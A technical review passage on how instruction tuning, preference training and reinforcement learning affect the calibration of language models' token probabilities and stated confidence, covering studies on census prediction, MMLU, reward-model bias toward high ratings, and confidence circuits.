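Cruz and colleagues also varied how many facts Mixtral 8x7B received about each person, from two to ten. Race and place of birth are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model with only those two facts would give most people similar probabilities. Both versions of the model became less confident with fewer facts, but the tuned model's probabilities varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, for a model that gives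 half the people 0% and the other half 100%.

Some spread is justified when all ten facts are available. For a calibrated model, the variance of the probabilities is the Brier score from giving everyone the average, minus the model's own Brier score. For XGBoost, that is 0.233 − 0.13, or about 0.10, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. The base model's probabilities were therefore much too close together, and the tuned model's were too far apart at their widest. Tuning still improved Mixtral 8x7B's Brier score on the full task from 0.21 to 0.18, because the base model's narrow spread had also added error.

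Four other tasks asked whether a person had a job, had moved in the past year, commuted for more than 20 minutes or had public health insurance. Across all five tasks, the published tables show that the ECE of token probabilities rose after tuning in 29 of 40 comparisons. It rose for all eight model pairs on commuting, but on health insurance it rose for four and fell for four. So tuning doesn't always increase calibration error, especially when the base model was already poorly calibrated.

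Average calibration can also hide differences between groups. On the income task, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents probabilities that were on average 17 points lower than it gave Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. The difference was 13 points for the tuned Yi 34B and much smaller for most of the other models.

### Stated probabilities improved

Another prompt asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person earned more than $50,000. Cruz and colleagues started the reply with "0." and took the model's most likely two digits after it, so the model couldn't answer 100%. The table below shows averages over the eight pairs and five tasks, calculated from the published results.

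| Average ECE | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Stated probability | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Later training made the models' token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of their stated probabilities. The tuned models could therefore still express uncertainty about these outcomes, even though the token probabilities of their answer letters didn't reflect it. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that chatbots' stated probabilities were often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

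However, stated probabilities had a slightly lower AUROC on four of the five tasks, probably because they produced more ties. For GPT-4o mini on the income task, the AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, while the ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Its Brier score, which had been slightly worse than predicting the average rate for everyone, improved from 0.24 to 0.16.

A model can also get a low ECE for its stated probabilities by giving nearly the same probability every time, as happened with hospital patients. When asked whether people had moved home, the tuned Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

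### Exam questions with and without the chat format

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat template, while base models receive plain text. A comparison between them could therefore reflect the format as well as the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU questions. They gave each question as plain text to both models in a pair, then gave it to the tuned model again in the chat template. In each case they read the token probabilities of the four answer letters.

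| | Accuracy: base → tuned, chat | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain text | ECE: tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

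Calibration got worse in all six pairs, although accuracy improved. On average, tuning alone added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. The format accounted for about half the increase in the two Llama models but almost none in Qwen3 4B.

Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies the paper reports are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, each accuracy is uncertain by two or three percentage points, and some of the base models' small ECEs could be due to chance. The increases in ECE for the Qwen and Gemma models are too large to be due to chance.

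As mentioned earlier, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, so these ECEs aren't directly comparable with those for chosen answers alone. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter 100% and is right a share $a$ of the time. Its ECE is $1-a$ on the chosen answers, but over all four options it is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-a) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

The same probabilities therefore appear only half as badly calibrated when the three rejected options count too.

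The published figures don't quite fit this description. With an accuracy of 58%, Gemma 3 4B's Brier score over all four options could be at most about 0.36, but the paper reports 0.416. That is close to what a model with the same accuracy would score if it were always certain and only its chosen answers were counted, so the table may cover only the chosen answers. This would affect comparisons with other studies, but not the comparison between base and tuned models.

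### A larger role for the format in trivia

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar change on 22,267 trivia questions without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after tuning, while its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply.

In a separate test on three pairs, they counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

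| Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues' counts don't fully support their conclusion that changes to the model itself account for most of the overconfidence. Even without the chat format, the tuned models made between 4 and 14 times as many of these errors as the base models, so the training clearly mattered. But removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama.

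The format may matter more here because chat replies can contain extra, easily predicted words, which raise the average token probability but not the probability of a single answer letter.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They showed the model the same question and answer in two ways, once with the answer as the model's own reply and once with it in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They repeated this for all four options.

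| How they measured confidence | Extra confidence in own answer, six open models | Extra confidence in own answer, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrases such as "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on school arithmetic, questions about misconceptions and MMLU questions asked without answer options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

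Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should total 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% per option, although only a quarter of the options are right. When the options were presented as the user's, the totals were lower, at about 135% to 243%, but still above 100%.

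Models often agree too readily with users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This can be reasonable, because if a model usually gets 73% of such questions right, an answer it chose itself deserves more confidence than one from an unknown user. But here the researchers attributed each of the four options to the model, including those it would have rejected. The experiment therefore shows that attribution affects confidence, but not how much it inflates confidence in answers the model chose itself.

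The prompts also differed in more than who gave the answer. One referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and their opening instructions differed too, so some of the effect could come from the wording.

Presenting the answer as the user's is still a simple way to reduce overconfidence. For the six open models, it lowered the average ECE from 0.61 to 0.43 for stated percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. However, most of the options are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration in this test. Giving every option 25% would produce a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answers presented as the user's, the average score was 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so even phrases did only slightly better than giving every option 25%. The study doesn't report the correctness AUROC, which would show whether the change helps to identify wrong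 answers.

On these questions, tuned models were worse calibrated than base models even when asked to state a confidence, the reverse of the census result. This may be because the MMLU prompt asked the model to judge an answer it had apparently just given, while the census prompt asked about an event, so the model had no answer to defend.

### Which part of later training is responsible?

Together, the census and MMLU experiments are good evidence that later training is a main source of overconfident token probabilities in open models. They also count against Gu and colleagues' description of high confidence as an intrinsic property of language models. How the prompt presents the answer usually seems to matter less than this training, at least when the confidence comes from a single answer letter. But both experiments compare finished models, whose developers had combined several kinds of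 training, so they can't show which kind caused the overconfidence.

Theory gives a reason to suspect that training that rewards preferred or successful answers may cause overconfidence. The penalty for predicting text poorly pushes a model towards calibrated token probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that it should also calibrate the model's confidence in whole answers, whenever the model can easily learn the correction. Instruction tuning on example replies uses the same penalty, but reward-based training does not.

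Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, has a different one. It trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair, the penalty is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is how much more the training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. The penalty keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the model can always reduce it by favouring the preferred answer even more strongly. If the data included people's disagreements about the same pair, there would be a limit. With a 60 to 40 split, for example, the average penalty is lowest when $\beta m$ is about 0.41. With only one verdict for each pair, there is no such limit.

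Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B on open-ended questions, measuring confidence by agreement among 50 replies. The base model and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Comparing versions of the same model gives more direct evidence than comparing finished models, but these results come from a single model family.

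In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the same tuned Qwen3-4B model in three ways on the same data. Training on example answers reduced its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its correctness AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made its confidence less reliable. Training on examples can therefore repair calibration. But these examples came from the same kinds of tasks as the test questions and included practice at judging answers, so the result does not rule out that ordinary instruction tuning can harm calibration.

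*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO improved accuracy more than training on examples did, but left the model overconfident. The paper attributes the overconfidence to written reasoning. After the model writes out its reasoning, it assigns near-certain probabilities to the tokens that follow, so there are few well-calibrated replies for the training to reward.

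Preference training may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of training and found that training on example replies had already narrowed the model's range of likely answers. Preference training then widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives. To separate these effects, researchers would need to start from one base model and vary one stage at a time, using the same questions and prompts throughout.

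## Commonsense questions and reward models that favour confident answers

The reward model used in preference training may be one source of overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tend to score a reply higher when it ends with a high confidence rating, even if the reply is poor.

### Ratings before and after preference training

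Leng and colleagues' main example is CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with five options each. An invented example is "Where would you put a wet umbrella when you come indoors?", with the options oven, stand, bookshelf, pillow and drawer. They used 1,221 questions. For each, the model gave a letter and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

They compared two pairs of publicly available models. One pair was a Llama-3-8B model trained on example replies and a version trained further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method for preference training with a reward model. The other was Tulu-2-7B and a version trained with DPO. Before preference training, both models' ratings covered a fairly wide range, but afterwards they bunched near the top of the scale. The same happened on five other sets of questions.

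### The same reply with a high or a low rating

To test the reward models, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse reply. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random rating to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward model scored two versions at a time.

| Condition | Versions compared | Result |
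|---|---|---|
| No ratings | Better reply and worse reply | Usually preferred the better reply |
| Ratings reversed | Better reply rated low, worse reply rated high | Preferred the worse reply much more often |
| Better reply only | Same reply, rated high and low | Preferred the high rating |
| Worse reply only | Same reply, rated high and low | Preferred the high rating |

The two scorers in the table are ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and the DPO version of Tulu. The latter can act as a reward model by scoring a reply on how much DPO raised its log probability. The other reward models the researchers tested had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias weakened but didn't disappear when they left out the instruction to state a confidence.

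It is reasonable for a reward model to score a good reply higher when it comes with a high confidence rating, so the evidence of bias comes from the worse replies. But a worse reply isn't always wrong. One rejected reply in the paper gives sensible advice on cleaning a car, and a confidence of 2 would be an odd rating for it. The reversed condition is more troubling, because a random confidence rating often outweighed a difference in quality that the reward model could otherwise detect.

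Leng and colleagues point out that reward models' training data rarely contain requests for confidence or replies that state it. The bias may therefore have come from something else, such as a preference for assured wording, but their experiment doesn't test where it came from.

### How the bias could reach the model

Even a small bias in the reward model could have a large effect. Suppose the language model is equally likely to give an answer a confidence rating of 5 or 9, and the reward model scores the version with the 9 higher by 0.1. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the formula given earlier for the optimal model multiplies the odds of the 9 by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. The model would choose 9 over 5 about 88% of the time. This increase is the same for right and wrong answers, so the ratings rise without becoming more informative.

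This can only happen directly if the model writes ratings during training. Leng and colleagues did not ask for ratings in their ordinary PPO run, so they did a second run with the same reward model and asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The second run tests their explanation more directly.

### Two corrections

One correction retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs of replies from each of twelve datasets and made a high-rated and a low-rated version of every reply. Write $y_c$ for the better reply, $y_r$ for the worse one, $h$ and $l$ for high and low ratings, $R$ for the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The penalty is

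$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

The left-hand term falls when the reward model scores the better reply higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the right-hand term falls when it scores the worse reply higher with a low rating. The method needs only the existing judgments about which reply is better, not an answer key.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the rating from the reply, gets a score $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and then calculates

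$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $w$ is 2, and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch of replies, the new $\Delta$ is 0.1 times the batch's average score plus 0.9 times the old $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ was 0.9 and the batch averages 1.9, it becomes 1.0.

When $\Delta$ is 1.0, a good reply that scores 2 receives a reward of 2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.8 with a rating of 9, and 1.4 with a rating of 2. A poor reply that scores 0 receives −0.8 with a rating of 9, and 0.6 with a rating of 2. A high rating therefore increases the reward only when the reply scores above the recent average.

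However, this reward doesn't encourage honest intermediate ratings. Suppose the model thinks a reply has a 70% chance of scoring 2 and a 30% chance of scoring 0. The expected adjustment is 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) × (s − 0.5), which is highest at a rating of 10. A reward based on the Brier score would be highest at 7. The retrained reward model has a similar weakness, because its training only compares high ratings with low ones.

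### What the corrections changed

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B answering CommonsenseQA without reasoning. The last column is the accuracy plus the ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Correctness AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
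| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| PPO with ratings requested | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| PPO with adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE here because accuracy rose more than confidence did, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it worsens calibration. PPO raised Llama's ECE on only two of the six question sets. It raised Mistral-7B's on five, but by less than 0.02 each time. The Llama model in this table differs from the PPO model in their earlier comparison, which may explain why its ratings shifted less.

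The run that requested ratings supports their explanation much better. Llama's confidence rose to nearly 100%, and its AUROC fell almost to chance. On school arithmetic, where the model had to answer without any working, its accuracy was 10.5%, its ECE was 0.895 and its AUROC was 0.5. With that accuracy, it would get the same ECE and AUROC by rating every answer 10. Mistral changed much less, possibly because Leng and colleagues trained it with smaller steps and a stronger penalty for moving away from its original probabilities.

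In a variation on the adjusted reward that kept $\Delta$ at its initial value, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225 and its accuracy was 77.2%, which again implies near-certainty. Scores usually rise during training, so most replies probably ended up above the fixed value, and the reward almost always favoured a high confidence rating.

Averaged over the six sets, Llama's ECE was 0.459 with ratings requested, 0.375 with the retrained reward model and 0.334 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy hardly changed. The average AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.556 with the retrained model and 0.542 with the adjusted reward. It had been 0.551 before preference training, so the corrections undid the harm from the biased reward but left the ratings little better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they had been at the start.

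Adding the same penalty to DPO worked better. For Mistral on CommonsenseQA, the ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.051, and the average AUROC over the six sets rose from 0.553 to 0.609.

These results support the idea that reward models can raise stated confidence, but they don't show that this is the only cause. Rewarding low ratings on poor replies would lower ratings whatever had made them high. Llama also averaged roughly 93% confidence with 72% accuracy before any preference training, so most of its overconfidence must have another source. Combining the two corrections gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, no better than ordinary PPO. This is puzzling because the adjusted reward removes the rating before the reward model scores the reply, so retraining the reward model to judge ratings should have made little difference.

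### Preference collapse

A bias towards high ratings can't explain why the token probabilities of answer letters are too high, since a model produces those without stating any confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference collapse, in which a model comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than people do. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, collapse means that

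$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

The left side is the model's probability for the preferred reply divided by its total probability for both replies, and the right side is the share of people who prefer that reply. If 70% of people prefer it, the left side would be 70% for a model that matched their preferences, but preference training can push it close to 100%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

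The researchers tested four open models that had been through RLHF or DPO on a mix of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The ECE of the token probabilities was 0.142–0.201. They then trained each model on 3,000 questions, using the standard loss for predicting the correct letter. On 2,000 other questions, the ECE fell to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose by 1–4 percentage points. Temperature scaling only reduced the ECE to 0.060–0.113. The training also reduced the ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069.

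Training the models on the question text as well made them more accurate but less well calibrated. Llama's accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, and its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.090.

We can't infer the cause of the overconfidence from the success of this repair, because training on right answers would reduce overconfidence from almost any source. Leng and colleagues' corrections don't establish the cause either. Xiao and colleagues also chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated. The official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so preference training doesn't always severely damage calibration.

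### Rewards for right answers

Developers also train models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the structure of this reward causes overconfidence. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and option A is right for 60% of them and B for the rest. The model gets 60% right if it always answers A, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% if it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

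Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way researchers grade models also rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on them encourage guessing.

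They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is then positive only if its chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one with a 95% chance has 0.5.

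This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would state a confidence of 95%. On these benchmarks, a model could guess and state a confidence of only 5% without losing any points. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. Measuring agreement between the replies would have detected uncertainty that the individual replies didn't express.

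*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests more directly whether the reward affects stated confidence, by training Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. Rewarding only correctness left the model the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score gave well-calibrated confidence. Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model showed the same trend.

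### Does reinforcement learning cause it, or fail to remove it?

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any answer with even a slight advantage until that probability is close to 1. They compared three kinds of further training, and the table shows how each affected Qwen3-4B's token probabilities on CommonsenseQA.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Correctness AUROC |
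|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.196 | 0.803 |
| Examples | 83.5% | 0.014 | 0.847 |
| GRPO | 80.2% | 0.189 | 0.786 |
| DPO | 81.8% | 0.172 | 0.803 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the average ECE over all seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. The average AUROC was almost unchanged with GRPO and fell from 0.806 to 0.785 with DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning created the overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* also reports that confidence after GRPO was almost indistinguishable from the starting model's.

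Other models' results on CommonsenseQA varied widely. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.295 and an accuracy of 69.7%, while GLM-4-9B had an ECE of 0.025 and an accuracy of 81.8%. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern models finish training with reinforcement learning. If GLM-4-9B did too, then reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model overconfident.

They also tested the practical effect of polarised confidence. On TriviaQA, the model rated its confidence in its own answer, and a program looked up documents whenever that confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31%, so about 6% of answers had a confidence between those values. After training on examples, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to choose how often the program looked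 things up. At a threshold of 70%, the program looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy improvement it would have got from looking up all of them.

### Starting from too narrow a range

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that adding a Brier-based reward to training is less effective at encouraging honest confidence when a model starts with a narrow range of stated probabilities. They asked Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B to answer each of a large set of mathematics problems ten times. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was concentrated at high values even among wrong answers.

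They then trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier-based reward described earlier. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't improve during training, and the model still gave only a few different confidence values. Its confidence also adjusted poorly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the $i$-th confidence value, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for the value's score $\eta_i$ before the softmax is

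$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Because of the factor $\pi_i$, a value the model rarely outputs gets a weak signal even if it would earn a much higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs either 95% or 30%. If it outputs 30% only once in a hundred replies, the signal to output it more often is about 25 times weaker than if it output both values equally often.

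Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and calculate the share $q$ that are right. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, each reply gets the target confidence

$$c^{*} = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

If 30 of the 50 replies are right, $q$ is 0.6, so the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, the model's success rate on the question. About 61% of all targets are exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers select equal numbers of replies for each target value. They train the model to state the target confidence on every reply, but train it on reasoning and answers only from the right replies, so that it doesn't learn to produce wrong ones.

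The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
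| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier-based reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier-based reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone greatly reduced the ECE, but on general questions it made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT improved the AUROC on both kinds of question. Wang and colleagues also tried four other reinforcement learning methods that reward accurate confidence. Starting from CalibSFT lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC for all four.

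CalibSFT both widens the range of stated probabilities and makes them more accurate, so its success doesn't prove that the narrow range was the main obstacle. CalibSFT also doesn't fully solve the problem on unfamiliar material. On general questions, the ECE was still between 0.17 and 0.19 with all five methods, and the models got fewer than half of the answers right.

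## The parts of the network that produce a high stated number

Comparing models before and after training can show when overconfidence appears. Some researchers instead look inside a trained model for the parts that make it state a confidence of 95 rather than 40.

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The components of a layer are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms the activations at each token separately. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine the scores for each possible next token. If changing a component's output lowers the stated confidence, that component probably helps to produce it.

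In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used this approach on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each. They found a small set of components that accounted for most of the models' preference for high numbers. Changing those components greatly reduced the calibration error, though in some cases this was probably because the models then gave every answer a similar low number.

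### Tracing the preference for high numbers

The models answered factual questions from MMLU and from two sets without answer options, PopQA and NQOpen. After each answer, in reply to a second message, they rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a copy of the conversation and changed only the answer, replacing the model's own with the true one. For example, when the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed it to "politician" in the copy.

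They then measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers just before it wrote its rating:

$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $H$ contains the ratings 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The score of the first token of rating $c$ is $z_c$. When the true answer replaced the model's own, the change in $G$ correlated with the change in the rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

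To find the components responsible, Zhao and colleagues used only the wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered $G$. In other cases it raised $G$ or made little difference, and mixing them could have made the effects cancel out. They then scored every connection from a component $a$ to a later component $b$:

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(o_a^{\text{own}} - o_a^{\text{true}}\right) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial G}{\partial i_b}}$$

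The bracketed term is the difference in $a$'s output between the two versions of the conversation. The other term measures how sensitive $G$ is to $b$'s input, averaged over five steps between the versions. So a connection scores highly if its signal changes a lot with the answer and that change has a large effect on $G$. A component's score is the sum of its connections' scores.

Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of more than 500,000 in each model, eliminated 74% to 79% of $G$ on PopQA and NQOpen. For Qwen on PopQA, $G$ fell from 10.05 to 2.13. These score differences correspond to odds of about 23,000 to 1 and about 8 to 1 in favour of a typical high rating over a typical low one.

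Most of the important components were the same for different kinds of question. Of the ten that ranked highest on PopQA, eight in Qwen and seven in Llama also ranked in the top ten on both other question sets. Most were in the middle and later layers. Several early MLPs also ranked highly in Llama, but removing any one of them had no effect. Rewording the request changed the ranking more than changing the kind of question did. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen how likely its answer was to be accurate, only six of the original ten remained in the top ten.

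### The model's own answer or the right one?

The circuit (a set of connected components) seems to respond to whether an answer is the one the model originally gave, rather than whether it is right. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen by replacing its wrong answers in four ways.

| Replacement for "architect" | Average change in $G$ | Original top ten components found again |
|---|---|---|
| True answer ("politician") | −8.50 | 10 |
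| Another wording of it ("political leader") | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer ("priest") | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase ("board game") | −8.68 | 7 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. That can't explain these falls in confidence, because the conversation presented all four replacement answers as the model's own. A simpler explanation is that the model favours the answer it was most likely to produce.

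The model may still have some sensitivity to correctness that the main circuit lacks. Zhao and colleagues found that circuit by searching cases where the true answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search in cases where the true answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with none of the same components in its top ten.

The confidence circuit also differed from the one that produced the answers. The published overlap implies that the two circuits shared three of their top ten components. Reward models that favour high ratings could have helped create the confidence circuit, but testing that would require looking for it in the base models, which the study didn't include.

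### A lower number for every answer

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to correct the ratings by changing the top ten components at the last token of the prompt. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average output in conversations containing the true answer. Steering kept the output but subtracted $\alpha$ times the average difference in that output between the two versions of the conversation. Neither method adjusted the correction to the individual question.

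| PopQA | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier score | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Ablation reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, probably by making its confidence ratings low for nearly every answer, right or wrong. If Llama got 20% of the questions right, giving every answer a confidence of 20% would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost the same as the 0.161 after ablation. The study doesn't report a correctness AUROC, so this explanation is an inference from the published scores.

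Qwen's results under strong steering are consistent with this. At $\alpha$ = 0.8, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. A model that got 17% of its answers right and stated 0% confidence in all of them would have the same scores.

With moderate steering, the ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because both models' Brier scores were lower, and so better, than a constant rating would get. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, Llama scored 0.146, compared with 0.16 for a constant 20%, and Qwen scored 0.130, compared with 0.141 for a constant 17%. A developer who chose the setting with the lowest ECE would pick ablation for Llama and apparently lose that information.

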